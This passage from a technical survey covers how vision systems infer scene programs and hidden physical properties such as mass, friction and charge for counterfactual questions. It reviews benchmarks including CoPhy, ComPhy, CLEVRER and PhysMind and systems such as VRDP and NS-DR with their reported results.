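In a photograph taken at an angle, equal gaps look smaller the farther away they are, so a regular pattern looks irregular. Straightening the picture requires knowing the camera's tilt, which many methods estimate from straight lines that the picture may not contain. In *Perspective Plane Program Induction from a Single Image*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2020) find the tilt and the pattern together. Their programs set the camera's tilt and then place objects on a flat surface in a grid, in circles, or in a mixture of the two.

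For each candidate, the system undoes the tilt and compares the image features at neighbouring positions in the pattern. If the tilt and spacing are right, every position shows a similar object and the differences are small. If the spacing is slightly off, the system can end up comparing an object with a gap, so the score has many false optima. The system therefore tries a coarse grid of starting values and refines each one.

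On 64 photographs from the internet, Li and colleagues' method estimated the camera direction with an average error of 4.5 degrees. The better of two existing methods, a network trained to find flat surfaces, was off by 23.8 degrees. Li and colleagues chose photographs with a regular pattern, which the network doesn't need.

The system also filled in erased parts of the photographs, a task close to asking what stands behind the box. With the program as a guide, its filled-in pixels were closer to the originals than those of the three methods it was compared with. It couldn't restore a person's head that had been erased, because the rest of the pattern held no information about heads. It also struggled with a scene made of several surfaces at different angles.

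### Objects that rest on each other

Most rooms have few neat rows of objects but many objects resting on other objects. *3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner et al., 2021) builds this regularity into a probabilistic program, code that makes random choices and so defines a probability for every scene it could produce. The program randomly chooses each object's type and then a tree that records which object rests on which. It places each object either freely in the room or with one face flat against a face of another object.

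All trees have the same prior probability, so the model does not penalize complicated trees. Contact still improves the score because it predicts an object's position more narrowly. Suppose free placement spreads an object's height evenly over one metre. The model lets the gap between touching faces vary by about 1 cm, so an object exactly at resting height is about 40 times as probable under contact as under free placement. This is an advantage of about 5 bits, before counting the object's orientation.

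For the likelihood, the system renders the distance from the camera to each visible surface and compares the result with a depth image from a sensor. Both become clouds of points in space. With K observed points y<sub>i</sub> and K̃ rendered points ỹ<sub>j</sub>, the likelihood is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K}\left(\frac{C}{B}+\frac{1-C}{\tilde K}\sum_{j=1}^{\tilde K}\frac{[\,\lVert y_i-\tilde y_j\rVert\le r\,]}{\tfrac{4}{3}\pi r^3}\right)$$

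An observed point counts as explained if it lies within a distance r of a rendered point. The term C/B, where C is the share of points expected to be stray and B is the volume of the scene, keeps a single stray point from making the whole product zero.

The search starts from a rough guess and makes random changes, such as nudging an object or moving it to a different place in the tree. It favours changes that improve the score but sometimes accepts ones that worsen it, so that it doesn't get stuck.

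Gothoskar and colleagues tested this method on 2,949 real images of household objects. It located a wooden block to within half a centimetre in 36% of cases, compared with 33% for a version without contacts and 7% for DenseFusion, a neural network that estimates positions directly. The contacts improved results for most objects, but usually by a few percentage points, so rendering and comparing accounted for much of the gain over DenseFusion. DenseFusion was more accurate on a few objects, including a coffee can and a mug, and ran about 20 times faster.

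They also describe a proof of concept in which the system infers the presence and position of a completely hidden object. A depth image provides evidence about such an object because it rules out every position where the object would be visible. But the model includes little physics. It allows objects to pass through each other and doesn't check whether a stack would fall over. Gothoskar and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen rule about contacts could make perception less reliable, for instance when the scene includes a person in a wheelchair.

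### Learning the language

People designed the language in all these systems, but LAPS, built by Wong and colleagues, learns part of its language. It starts with basic functions for handling lists and attributes and searches for programs that solve a set of training tasks. When a piece of code keeps recurring, LAPS can add it to its library as a new command. The criterion is again description length, so a new command is worth adding if it reduces the combined length of the library and all the solutions.

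Favouring shorter programs doesn't always produce the most useful commands. Wong and colleagues note that, in a drawing task, this criterion may favour a command for polygons with sides of length 3 over one for polygons of any size, if the training pictures happen to use that length. They address this by giving the system descriptions of the tasks in ordinary language. A word such as "gon" that appears in many descriptions suggests that the system should have a command for polygons in general.

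One set of tasks presents CLEVR scenes as lists of objects, so no vision is involved. It includes ordinary questions and hypothetical edits such as "What if you removed all of the gray metal things?" and "What if all the blue metal things became rubber things?" CLEVR's own question programs can't express these edits because their language has no way to produce a changed scene. LAPS solved 95.9% of the test tasks on average. DreamCoder, the system it extends, learns without descriptions and solved 73.9%.

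The learned library accounts for much of this result. A search through programs, without a network to guide it or any descriptions at test time, solved 27.8% of the tasks with the basic functions, 53.6% with DreamCoder's library and 93.0% with LAPS's library.

The result is limited evidence about what-if questions. Each task comes with seven scenes and the correct result for each, and a program solves the task if it reproduces those results. The system therefore has to find the rule behind a change it has already seen, which is easier than predicting the outcome of a new one. The scores also combine the edits with the ordinary questions. Finally, LAPS finds a program for the task, which is closer to a question program than to a scene program.

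### Language models that write scene code

Language models are trained on a great deal of code, which makes them natural candidates for writing scene programs. In *Re-Thinking Inverse Graphics With Large Language Models*, Kulits, Feng and colleagues (2024) connected a fairly small language model, with 7 billion parameters, to a network that encodes images. They trained it on 4,000 CLEVR-style pictures, each paired with code that runs in Blender, a widely used 3D graphics program.

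They then swapped the colours of cubes and cylinders, as in the CLEVR experiment described earlier. On familiar combinations, both their language model and the scene parser from NS-VQA identified more than 99% of the shapes. On the swapped ones, the language model still got about 93% right, while the parser got 34%. The parser identified almost none of the cubes and cylinders correctly, and nearly all its correct answers were spheres, whose colours hadn't changed. It had apparently learned to tell cubes from cylinders by their colour.

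The code in this experiment is a series of commands that each add one object, without any loops. It corresponds to the 35-bit list in the cylinder example. One can edit the code and render it again, but it contains no pattern from which to infer a hidden object. The model didn't work consistently on real photographs of scenes.

By 2026, researchers were using general-purpose VLMs to infer scene programs without special training. *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent* reports that even strong VLMs have trouble writing accurate code for a complex scene in one attempt. In its system, VIGA, the model repeatedly writes code, renders it, inspects the result and revises. *Thinking in Blender* (2026) divides the work into stages for geometry, materials, composition and lighting, with a VLM both writing and checking the code. From one image, it produces a scene that a user can edit, relight or view from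 another angle. Working in stages made the reconstructions substantially more faithful.

These systems return to the old cycle of proposing, rendering and comparing, but use a VLM's judgement instead of a formula. A good match with the original picture doesn't determine what is out of view. The list and the loop for the six cells would match it equally well. A VLM that chooses the loop does so because of something it learned in training, and nobody can directly read the strength of that preference in bits.

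### Inverting an image generator

The same scoring also works without any code. Kiruga, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Infer3D*, use a generator, G, which is a network that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic picture of, say, a fire hydrant. Another network, Φ, turns that picture into a 3D object. The system adjusts the numbers z and the camera settings θ until the object, seen through that camera, matches the photograph I:

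$$\hat z,\hat\theta=\arg\max_{z,\theta}\big[\log p(I\mid S,\theta)+\log p(z)+\log p(\theta)\big],\qquad S=\Phi(G(z))$$

This is the earlier score with z in place of the program. A hydrant has a high prior probability if it resembles the hydrants in the generator's training pictures, whether or not it has a short description. In practice, the system penalises values of z that move far from the average of its starting guesses. It starts with 600 combinations of z and camera angle, improves them step by step, and drops the worst until five are left.

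Kiruga and colleagues scored the results on views that the photograph doesn't show, so this is a test of unobserved states. They used a standard measure of image similarity in decibels, where higher is better. For hydrants photographed from unfamiliar angles, Infer3D scored 18.5 and Splatter Image, a network that produces the 3D object in a single pass, scored 15.7. From familiar angles, Splatter Image was slightly better, at 21.5 to 20.6. Infer3D had an advantage in the hydrant test because it also received the true depth of the visible surfaces. Without the depth, it scored 17.5 in a separate comparison, still better than Splatter Image.

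The search takes nearly three minutes per picture, so Kiruga and colleagues use it only when the generator can't reproduce a photograph well at the first attempt. If it can, the photograph is probably of a familiar kind, and the fast network handles it. When a tenth of the pictures were unfamiliar, this cut the average time per picture to 19 seconds and gave better results than using either method for everything.

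Infer3D does not have a description of the scene that someone could read. It can fill in the back of a hydrant because it has learned what hydrants look like. But it has no line that specifies how many objects are in a row, so nobody can change that number and run the scene again.

### What each system needs in advance

| System | Input for each scene or task | Supplied beforehand |
|---|---|---|
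| Liu and colleagues | One image | The language; 20,000 synthetic scenes with correct outlines, attributes and programs |
| Tian and colleagues | A complete 3D shape | A language for furniture; simple templates; unlabelled real shapes |
| Li and colleagues | One photograph | The language; a pretrained network for image features; the assumption of one flat surface with one regular pattern |
| Gothoskar and colleagues | A colour and depth image, with the number and types of objects | Five depth images of each type of object; the contact rule |
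| Wong and colleagues | Seven object lists with correct results | Basic functions; 212 training tasks with descriptions |
| Kulits and colleagues | One image | A pretrained language model and image encoder; 4,000 pictures with code; a fixed set of objects to draw |
| *Thinking in Blender* | One image | A pretrained VLM; Blender |
| Kiruga and colleagues | One image, in some tests with depth | A trained image generator; a trained network that turns images into 3D objects |

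Systems that infer programs from scenes have moved from requiring hand-made languages and labelled scenes to requiring large pretrained networks. This makes the newer systems more flexible, but it is also harder to know what they assume about the unseen parts of a scene.

A fixed vocabulary can also cause mistakes about visible objects. Kulits and colleagues trained a version of their model on chairs, sofas and tables in single colours, then showed it furniture with multicoloured textures. It sometimes described one such object as several single-coloured ones put together. The rendering may look roughly right, but counting the chairs in the code will give the wrong number.

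## Inferring properties that no frame shows

A scene program can specify the position of every object on a table, including those out of view. Predicting how the objects will move also requires their mass, friction and electric charge, which no single picture shows. Two balls can look identical and differ tenfold in mass. To predict what would happen in an altered scene, a system must first estimate these properties from how the objects moved in the observed one. This estimation is the abduction step of Pearl's procedure, applied to physics.

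### Weighing a ball by watching a collision

Suppose a 1 kg ball rolling at 2 m/s hits a resting ball of the same size head-on, and the second ball leaves at 1 m/s. If the collision is elastic, meaning that no kinetic energy turns into heat or sound, the second ball leaves at speed

$$w = \frac{2m_1}{m_1+m_2}\,v$$

where v is the first ball's speed before impact and m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the masses. With the observed speeds, 1 = 4/(1 + m<sub>2</sub>), so the second ball weighs 3 kg.

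If the first ball had weighed 3 kg, the formula says the second would have left at (6/6) × 2 = 2 m/s, since its own mass is still 3 kg. A model that took the second ball to weigh 1 kg, perhaps because the balls are the same size, would wrongly answer (6/4) × 2 = 3 m/s, even with a perfect simulator.

The video gives only the ratio of the masses, m<sub>2</sub>/m<sub>1</sub> = 2v/w − 1 = 3. Balls of 10 and 30 kg would move exactly the same way, so the figure of 1 kg must come from another source. We wouldn't need that figure to work out what would happen if the first ball were three times as heavy.

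Inferring other properties requires other events. A sliding box slows down at a rate of μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². If the box goes from 2 to 1 m/s in half a second, μ is about 0.2. This rate doesn't depend on mass, so footage of a box sliding freely cannot reveal its weight. Electric charge pulls objects together or pushes them apart before they touch. Reversing every charge would leave all the motion unchanged, so a video can show at most whether two charges are alike or opposite.

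### CoPhy: one observed run, one altered start

Baradel, Neverova and colleagues (2019), in *CoPhy*, built a benchmark around this kind of abduction. The system watches a six-second run, which consists of a first frame A and the frames that follow, B. It then receives an altered first frame C, in which an object has a new position or is missing, and has to predict D, the 3D positions of all the objects as the altered scene plays out. Both runs have the same hidden properties, which Baradel and colleagues call confounders. There are three scenarios:

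| Scenario | What happens | Hidden properties | Possible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block tower | Three or four stacked cubes stay up or fall | Each block's mass (1 or 10) and friction (0.5 or 1); a sideways component of gravity | Move or remove a block |
| Balls | Two to six balls bounce around | Each ball's mass and friction | Move or remove a ball |
| Collision | A moving ball or cylinder hits a resting one | Each object's mass and friction | Move an object |

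For every set-up, at least two combinations of hidden properties lead to clearly different motion. About half of the altered towers stay up. The altered first frame alone is therefore not enough to predict the outcome reliably.

During training, CoPhyNet, the network that Baradel and colleagues designed, receives the true positions of the objects in both runs but never their masses or friction, or the direction of gravity. It locates the objects in the images, then processes the observed run to produce a list of numbers for each object. A second part of the network combines these lists with the altered first frame and predicts the new motion step by step. Nobody specifies what the numbers should represent, but they come to carry information about the hidden properties during training because that makes the predictions of the second run more accurate. To check this, Baradel and colleagues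 trained a simple linear classifier to read each block's mass and friction from its list. It got both right for about two thirds of the blocks, compared with 25% for guessing.

They also compared CoPhyNet with plain forecasting, in which a network predicts the motion without having seen the observed run. One of these forecasters was the Interaction Network, an earlier design for predicting how objects affect each other. The figures are mean squared errors in position, so lower is better:

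| Scenario | Interaction Network | CoPhyNet | Interaction Network with the true hidden properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-block towers | 0.318 | 0.294 | 0.296 |
| Four balls | 4.785 | 1.978 | 2.069 |
| Collisions | 0.701 | 0.173 | 0.332 |

CoPhyNet's advantage is large for balls and collisions but small for towers, perhaps partly because the observed run shows how fast a ball starts out and a single frame doesn't. This could also explain how CoPhyNet beat a forecaster that received the true masses and friction.

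Towers are a cleaner test because they start at rest. With three blocks, the error was 0.349 for a version without the first run, 0.285 for CoPhyNet, and 0.248 for a version given the true hidden properties. Using the first run therefore reduced the error a little under two thirds as much as using the true properties did.

In the comparison with people, a hundred online participants had ten seconds to click where each block of a three-block tower would end up, in images 448 pixels wide. They were off by 58.6 pixels on average when they saw only the altered tower, and by 54.5 when they had also watched the observed run. CoPhyNet was off by 28.3 pixels, which Baradel and colleagues call superhuman. Assuming that no block would move also beat people by a wide margin, with an error of 32.8 pixels. That assumption is exactly right for towers that stay up, while a person who wrongly expects a fall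 clicks far from the true positions. Participants may also have assumed that if the first tower fell, the second would too. The experiment therefore shows that people are poor at marking exact landing spots under time pressure, but it doesn't show that they reason badly about hidden properties.

### Fitting a physics engine to a video

CoPhyNet's lists of numbers have no units. VRDP, the system that Ding, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe in *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language*, estimates named quantities such as mass and velocity. It uses a *physics engine*, which is software that computes motion from forces and collisions. VRDP first tracks the objects in the video and converts their positions to a view from above. It then looks for the physical quantities θ that make the simulated positions match the observed ones as closely as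 possible:

$$\text{error}(\theta)=\sum_t \lVert \text{simulated position}_t(\theta)-\text{observed position}_t\rVert^2$$

The engine is *differentiable*, so the system can calculate how a small change in any quantity would change the simulated motion. In the collision above, suppose the first guess for the second ball's mass is 1 kg. In the simulation, the ball then leaves at 2 m/s, which is 1 m/s too fast. At this guess, each extra kilogram lowers the speed by about 1 m/s, so the next guess is 2 kg. Repeating the calculation gives 2.75 kg, then 2.98 kg, and soon 3 kg. VRDP uses the same principle in a more elaborate search for many quantities at once.

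Fitting everything together can go wrong because one error can hide another. If the estimated starting speed is too high, for example, a wrong mass can partly make up for it. Ding and colleagues therefore fit the quantities in order:

1. Estimate the objects' sizes and the resistance coefficients, which are the same in every video, from ten videos together.
2. Use the frames before an object's first collision to estimate its starting position, angle and velocity.
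3. Keep those fixed and estimate mass and bounciness from the collisions, using the first 40 frames, then 80, then all 128.

When they fitted everything at once instead, accuracy on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions was 49.6% rather than 84.3%.

Named quantities are also easy to change. Ding and colleagues wrote new questions about CLEVRER-style videos, such as which collisions would not have happened if the blue sphere had been much heavier. To answer, VRDP multiplies the sphere's mass by five and reruns the scene. After training on 25 videos with such questions, it got 75.6% of the test questions right, compared with 26.7% for Aloe, a network without a physics engine.

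These results don't establish that VRDP can tell heavy objects from light ones. All objects in CLEVRER have the same physical properties, so a system that assigned every object the same mass would lose no accuracy.

### Properties that vary from scene to scene

In the *ComPhy* benchmark, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2022) make mass and charge independent of appearance, so a red sphere that is heavy in one set of videos can be light in the next. They reject a fixed link, such as making all red objects heavy, because a system could then memorise which colours are heavy without inferring anything from motion. Each set contains a five-second target video and four two-second reference videos of the same objects interacting. The reference videos have no labels, so the system has to work out, for instance, that two objects have the same kind of charge because they repel each other.

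The questions are factual ("Is the blue sphere heavier than the gray cube?"), predictive, or counterfactual, with an object given a different mass or charge. Predictive and counterfactual questions come with several options, each true or false, and in the table below an answer counts as correct only if every option is labeled correctly.

| System | Factual | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
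| Random guessing | 29.7% | 22.6% | 9.1% |
| Aloe, target video only | 54.3% | 35.2% | 20.8% |
| Aloe, with reference videos | 57.7% | 37.1% | 22.2% |
| CPL | 80.5% | 56.4% | 29.1% |
| CPL with the true properties | 100% | 74.0% | 35.3% |
| People | 90.6% | 75.9% | 52.9% |

The reference videos barely helped Aloe. Chen and colleagues' system, CPL, infers hidden properties with a separate network, which they trained with correct labels. The network estimates a mass for each object and a relation for each pair (same charge, opposite charge or no force), then merges the results from all the videos. It got about 90% of the mass labels and 91% of the charge relations right. A similar network that saw only the target video got 59% and 70%.

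Even with the true properties, though, CPL answered only 35.3% of the counterfactual questions correctly. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to the learned simulator, which becomes unreliable over longer periods.

A follow-up, *Compositional Physical Reasoning of Objects and Events from Videos* (2024), describes a system called PCR that learns mass and charge from questions and answers, without property labels. One of its training methods uses a clue in the questions. If a question asks what would happen if the purple object were heavier, the purple object can't already be heavy. Adding this clue raised PCR's accuracy on charge from 44.8% to 68.1% and on mass from 80.8% to 86.8%. The clue is also a weakness in the benchmark, because ComPhy has only two masses. The words "if the sphere were lighter" imply that the sphere is heavy, so a system could use them to skip the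 abduction step.

PCR did worse on real footage of magnets and of heavy and light objects. It answered 36.5% of the counterfactual questions correctly, while people answered 88.9% correctly.

### Properties that go with appearance

In *CRIPP-VQA* (Patel, Gokhale and colleagues, 2022), an object's appearance determines its mass, a design that Chen and colleagues rejected. Every combination of shape, colour and texture has a fixed mass of 2 or 14, so all teal aluminium cubes, for example, weigh 2. The system never receives these values, but it can learn them from the collisions in thousands of training videos. It then only needs to recognise an object to know its mass, so the test relies less on abduction from a single case. The survey *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) similarly notes that the hidden variables in CRIPP-VQA's standard test are not truly relational, unlike ComPhy's.

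The design allows one new kind of counterfactual question, in which an object is replaced with one that isn't in the video, such as a sphere with a cube. Nothing in the video reveals the cube's mass, so the system has to know it from elsewhere. The other counterfactual questions involve removing or adding an object, and planning questions call for an action that would cause or prevent a given collision. Patel and colleagues check the proposed plans by running them in the simulator.

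| Question type | Text-only network | Best video network |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 53.8% | 71.0% |
| Remove an object (per option) | 54.7% | 65.5% |
| Replace an object (per option) | 50.5% | 56.8% |
| Add an object (per option) | 51.6% | 67.4% |
| Planning | 8.1% | 32.6% |

The best video network was a modified version of Aloe. Its weakest counterfactual category was replacement, the change that most directly involves mass. Six people got 90.0% on descriptive questions, 78.9% on counterfactual questions and 58.9% on planning.

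Patel and colleagues also separated first collisions from later ones. When an object was removed, the network correctly predicted 90.5% of the first collisions that occurred but only 62.5% of the later ones. First collisions depend mostly on the visible paths, while later ones depend on how the masses divided the momentum. Small errors in position also accumulate, so mass may not account for the whole drop. But accuracy on removal questions fell close to chance when the test videos had zero friction or included objects with an unfamiliar mass, as one would expect if the network had memorised typical outcomes.

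### Velocity and acceleration in three dimensions

Velocity is easier to infer than mass because two frames can be enough, though not always, since a car driving straight at the camera hardly moves in the image. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional 4D Dynamic Scenes Understanding with Physics Priors for Video Question Answering*, test velocity inference with DynSuperCLEVR, a set of two-second videos of toy-like vehicles against realistic backgrounds. Factual questions cover how fast a vehicle is moving, whether it is accelerating or floating, and what it hits. Predictive questions are about later collisions, and counterfactual questions are about what would happen if a vehicle's initial velocity or acceleration were different.

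NS-4DPhysics estimates each vehicle's position and orientation frame by frame. It multiplies a score for how well a rendering of the vehicle matches the frame by a score for how close the estimate is to the physics engine's prediction from the previous frame. These scores act as the likelihood and the prior, as in program induction, except that the prior favors motion consistent with physics instead of short programs.

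| System | Velocity | Acceleration | Collision | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 58.8% | 57.7% | 47.1% | 56.9% | 58.2% |
| PLLaVA | 55.0% | 63.8% | 46.6% | 67.5% | 73.5% |
| NS-4DPhysics | 88.7% | 83.7% | 88.5% | 85.7% | 74.5% |
| NS-4DPhysics without the physics score | 81.4% | 81.3% | 74.9% | 78.8% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o with NS-4DPhysics's reconstruction as text | 66.7% | 54.6% | 71.6% | 57.1% | 51.1% |

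The physics score helped most with collisions, where a small error in position can decide whether two vehicles touch. A text description of the reconstructed scene greatly improved GPT-4o's answers about collisions in the video but worsened its answers about altered scenes. GPT-4o had the positions and velocities but still had to compute what would follow from them.

PLLaVA, an open VLM for video, almost matched NS-4DPhysics on counterfactual questions. These are true-or-false questions, and there are only 989 of them across all 1,200 videos. Only 100 of those videos are for testing, so a difference of one point means little.

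### Vision-language models and hidden properties

The follow-up to *ComPhy* also tested GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, which answered 8.9% of the counterfactual questions correctly, no better than guessing. However, GPT-4V received frames only from the target video, not from the reference videos, which contain much of the evidence about mass and charge, so this result is a poor measure of its ability to infer those properties.

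In *PhysMind*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test with newer models. They used 384 videos from Physion++, a benchmark in which objects first move in ways that reveal their mass, friction or bounciness. The model must then predict whether a red object will touch a yellow one. Random guessing was right 49.0% of the time, Gemini-3-Flash 51.6% and GPT-5.5 58.1%. With 384 yes-or-no questions, luck typically shifts a score by two or three points, so GPT-5.5 did better than chance, but only a little.

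PhysMind uses Gemini-3-Flash and vision tools to reconstruct the scene in 3D. Like VRDP, it then fits velocities, friction, mass ratios and bounciness to the observed motion. This raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy from 53.1% to 64.1% on collisions that depend on mass, and from 46.9% to 64.1% on collisions that depend on friction. Overall it reached 59.6%, only six more correct answers than GPT-5.5. Explicit fitting helped the weaker VLM considerably but left the task far from solved.

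*Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models* (2025) prompts networks pretrained on video to estimate such properties directly, without a physics engine. The premise is that these networks learned the relevant cues in training.

### When the video leaves the answer open

Some hidden properties don't affect anything a particular video shows. VRDP can't estimate the mass of an object that never collides with anything, so Ding and colleagues assign it a default mass. PhysMind can infer mass ratios among objects linked by collisions, but not between two groups that never touch. If an altered scene brings the groups together, PhysMind uses the values of objects that look similar.

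Removing an object often causes this kind of new contact. In the tabletop scene from the beginning, the ball never touches the red cube. If the cylinder were removed, the cube's mass would affect how far the ball knocked it, though not whether the ball reached it. Nothing in the clip reveals how the ball's mass compares with the cube's.

A video, like a single picture, can leave an object's size and distance undetermined, and then its speed is undetermined too. *QuantiPhy* (2025), a benchmark of more than 3,300 numerical questions about videos, deals with this by supplying one real measurement. For example, a model given an object's size has to estimate its speed in real units.

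A missing property doesn't always prevent a useful answer. Return to the two balls, but suppose the camera loses sight of the first one at the moment of impact, and we no longer know that the collision was elastic. Let e be the ratio of the balls' speed of separation to their speed of approach, which is 1 for an elastic collision and 0 if they move off together. The second ball's speed of 1 m/s now fits any mass of 1 + 2e kg, from 1 to 3 kg. If the first ball had weighed 3 kg, the second would have left at

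$$\frac{3(1+e)}{2+e}\ \text{m/s},$$

which lies between 1.5 and 2 m/s. Would it have left faster than it actually did? Yes, for every possible e. Would it have left faster than 1.8 m/s? That depends on whether e is above one half, so the video doesn't settle it.

A good system should therefore check its answer under every value that fits the video. If they all give the same answer, it can state that answer without reservation. If they don't, it should give the range, or a probability together with the assumption behind it, and ideally say what observation would settle the question. Here, seeing the first ball bounce back at 1 m/s would settle it, because the balls would then be separating at 2 m/s, as fast as they approached, which requires e to be 1. Default values like VRDP's are reasonable for running a simulation, but the system should tell the user when an answer depends on one.

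*PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) devotes a separate part of its benchmark for VLMs to what a video can't determine. Some questions test whether a model recognises that a property such as friction can't be determined from the video. Others concern outcomes that the video leaves open. The correct option for these is always "Indeterminate", so a model could get them all right by always choosing it, without examining the video. A stricter test would ask the same question about two videos, one with a collision that settles the answer and one without it, and give credit only if the model answers for the first and declines to answer for the second.

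## Changing the scene and running it forward

To answer a counterfactual question, a system estimates masses and velocities (the abduction step), then makes the imagined change and computes what follows. The video benchmark CLEVRER tests the last two steps almost on their own, since its objects all have the same physical properties.

### How CLEVRER makes its questions

Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *CLEVRER*, generated 20,000 five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders that slide across a table and collide. The objects look like those in CLEVR, but they are all the same size so that nothing bounces upwards. No two objects in a video look alike. The software begins with one moving object, adds another on course to hit it, and continues in this way. A physics engine computes seven seconds of motion. The video shows the first five, and questions about the future cover the last two.

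The benchmark has more than 300,000 questions:

| Type | Number | Example | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 219,918 | How many metal objects are moving when the video ends? | The recorded motion and events |
| Explanatory | 33,811 | Which of these events is responsible for the collision between the two spheres? | The chain of events leading up to the collision |
| Predictive | 14,298 | What will happen next? | The two seconds held back |
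| Counterfactual | 37,253 | Without the gray object, which event will happen? | The events of the same scene without the object |

Every question has a question program, as in CLEVR. The last three types are multiple choice, and each option has a program too. Suppose one option for the counterfactual question in the table is that the cube collides with the red object. In slightly simplified form, the two programs are:

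```
option = filter_collision(filter_collision(all_events, cube), red object)
answer = belong_to(option, get_counterfact(gray object))
```

The list `all_events` contains every possible event, and the first line picks one of them. The function `get_counterfact` returns the events that would happen without the gray object, and the second line checks whether the chosen event is among them. Replacing `get_counterfact` with the list of events from the held-back two seconds gives the program for a predictive question. Producing the list of events is harder than the logic in these programs.

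A system can answer explanatory questions by tracing the recorded events backwards, without imagining any change. Yi and colleagues say that an event causes the next event involving the same object, and that it is responsible for everything further down the chain. By this definition, a light touch early in the video can be responsible for a later collision that would have happened anyway.

### Right options and right questions

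Yi and colleagues first trained existing networks on CLEVRER's questions and answers. The best one on counterfactual questions was MAC (V+), an adapted CLEVR network that also received each object's outline and attributes. It answered 86.4% of the descriptive questions correctly but only 25.1% of the counterfactual ones.

Those two figures are on different scales. A descriptive question has a single one-word answer. A counterfactual question has up to four options, about 3.5 on average, and the system must judge each one true or false. *Per-option accuracy* is the share of these judgements that are right. *Per-question accuracy* counts a question as correct only if every judgement on it is right. If a system gets 74% of options right and its errors are independent, its chance of getting a whole three-option question right is

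$$0.74^3 \approx 0.41$$

With four options the chance is 0.30, so a system can judge three quarters of the individual events correctly and still appear to fail most of the test.

MAC (V+) judged 63.5% of the counterfactual options correctly, compared with about half for random guessing, so it had learned a little. A network that read the questions without seeing the video got 53.8% of the options right but only 3.1% of the whole questions, below the 10.3% that random answers achieve. Always giving the most common answer does even worse, at 1.0%, because most questions mix true and false options. A system that gives similar answers to every option can therefore score below chance on whole questions without judging individual options worse than chance.

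Information about separate objects helped MAC, which scored 13.7% on counterfactual questions without it. But this information wasn't enough. TVQA+, another network with similar information, scored 48.9% on predictive questions but only 4.1% on counterfactual ones. Yi and colleagues concluded that the networks also lacked a model of how objects move and affect each other.

### NS-DR, part by part

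To test this, they built a system with such a model. NS-DR, short for Neuro-Symbolic Dynamic Reasoning, extends the NS-VQA design from still images to video. It has four parts, which need different amounts of help from people:

| Part | What it does | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Frame parser | Outlines the objects in each frame and names their colour, material and shape | 4,000 frames with correct outlines and attributes |
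| Question parser | Translates questions and options into programs | Programs for 1,000 questions and, for multiple choice, 4,000 options |
| Learned simulator | Predicts motion and collisions | Labelled collisions; the objects' tracks come from the frame parser |
| Program executor | Runs the programs on the lists of objects and events | Hand-written Python functions |

The simulator is a neural network called PropNet. It treats the scene as a graph in which every object is a node and every pair of objects that might interact has a relation between them. It receives each object's position and appearance over a few recent moments and passes influences along the relations in rounds:

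$$e_k^{\,l}=f_R\big(c_k,\;h_u^{\,l-1},\;h_v^{\,l-1}\big)\qquad\quad h_i^{\,l}=f_O\Big(c_i,\;\sum_k e_k^{\,l},\;h_i^{\,l-1}\Big)$$

Here h<sub>i</sub><sup>l</sup> is the influence that has reached object i after round l, and e<sub>k</sub><sup>l</sup> is the influence passing along relation k, which connects objects u and v. The sum covers all relations that involve object i. The terms c<sub>k</sub> and c<sub>i</sub> encode the current state, and f<sub>R</sub> and f<sub>O</sub> are trained networks. NS-DR uses two rounds, so one object can affect another through a third within a single step. PropNet then predicts where each object will be next and which pairs will collide, and repeating the step produces a trajectory.

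To answer a counterfactual question, NS-DR deletes the object and its relations from the graph and runs PropNet from the beginning of the video. The executor then checks each option against the resulting events.

NS-DR answered 88.1% of the descriptive questions correctly, 79.6% of the explanatory, 68.7% of the predictive and 42.2% of the counterfactual. The drop from predictive to counterfactual questions is partly due to the scoring, which counts a question as correct only if every option is judged correctly. Predictive questions have two options, and NS-DR got 82.9% of those options right, which matches its per-question score, since 0.829² is 0.687. It got 74.1% of the counterfactual options right. If those questions also had two options, its score would be about 55%, so the number of options accounts for roughly half of the drop.

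Yi and colleagues suspected that the length of the simulation explained the other half. A predictive question requires simulating only the two seconds after the video, while a counterfactual question requires simulating the whole video again and then some time beyond it. Detecting collisions wasn't the main problem. In one variant, PropNet predicted only the motion, and the system inferred collisions from sudden changes in velocity, but accuracy on counterfactual questions barely changed, at 42.0%.

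### How a small error grows

Collisions make long simulations fragile. Take flat discs with a radius of 5 cm that slide without friction between them. One disc hits another head-on, and the struck disc travels 50 cm before hitting a third. When two discs touch, their centres are 10 cm apart, and the struck disc leaves along the line through the centres. If the simulated path of the first disc is off by a sideways distance b, the direction of the struck disc is off by an angle θ with

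$$\sin\theta=\frac{b}{10\text{ cm}}$$

An error of 1 cm turns the struck disc's path by about 6 degrees, so after 50 cm the disc is 5 cm off course. It still hits the third disc, but at an angle, so the third disc leaves in a direction that is 30 degrees wrong. Each collision has multiplied the error by five, so after another 50 cm the third disc is 25 cm off course and misses a fourth disc that it should have hit.

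A simulator can be accurate from one frame to the next and still get the last collision in a chain wrong. The resulting wrong answer looks the same as one caused by misunderstanding what removing an object does. Telling the two causes apart requires changing one part of the system while keeping the rest fixed.

### Simulating only what the change affects

*Think Before You Simulate* (Ishay, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CRCG (counterfactual reasoning using a causal graph), a method that uses observed motion NS-DR discarded. When an object is removed from the scene, each remaining object moves exactly as it did in the video until the effects of the removal reach it. Up to that point, its observed path is usually more accurate than any simulation.

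To trace the effects of removing an object, CRCG builds a graph from the collisions in the video, with a node for every object at the time of each collision. An arrow runs from each object's node to its node at the next collision time, and each collision adds arrows in both directions between the two objects involved. A node is *affected* if it belongs to the removed object or can be reached from that object by following arrows. For each remaining object, simulation must begin no later than the frame of its first affected node.

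In an example from Ishay and colleagues, a video shows five objects, colored orange, purple, cyan, green and blue. The cyan and green objects collide at frame 30, green and blue at frame 55, and purple and cyan at frame 100. The question is what would happen without the blue object.

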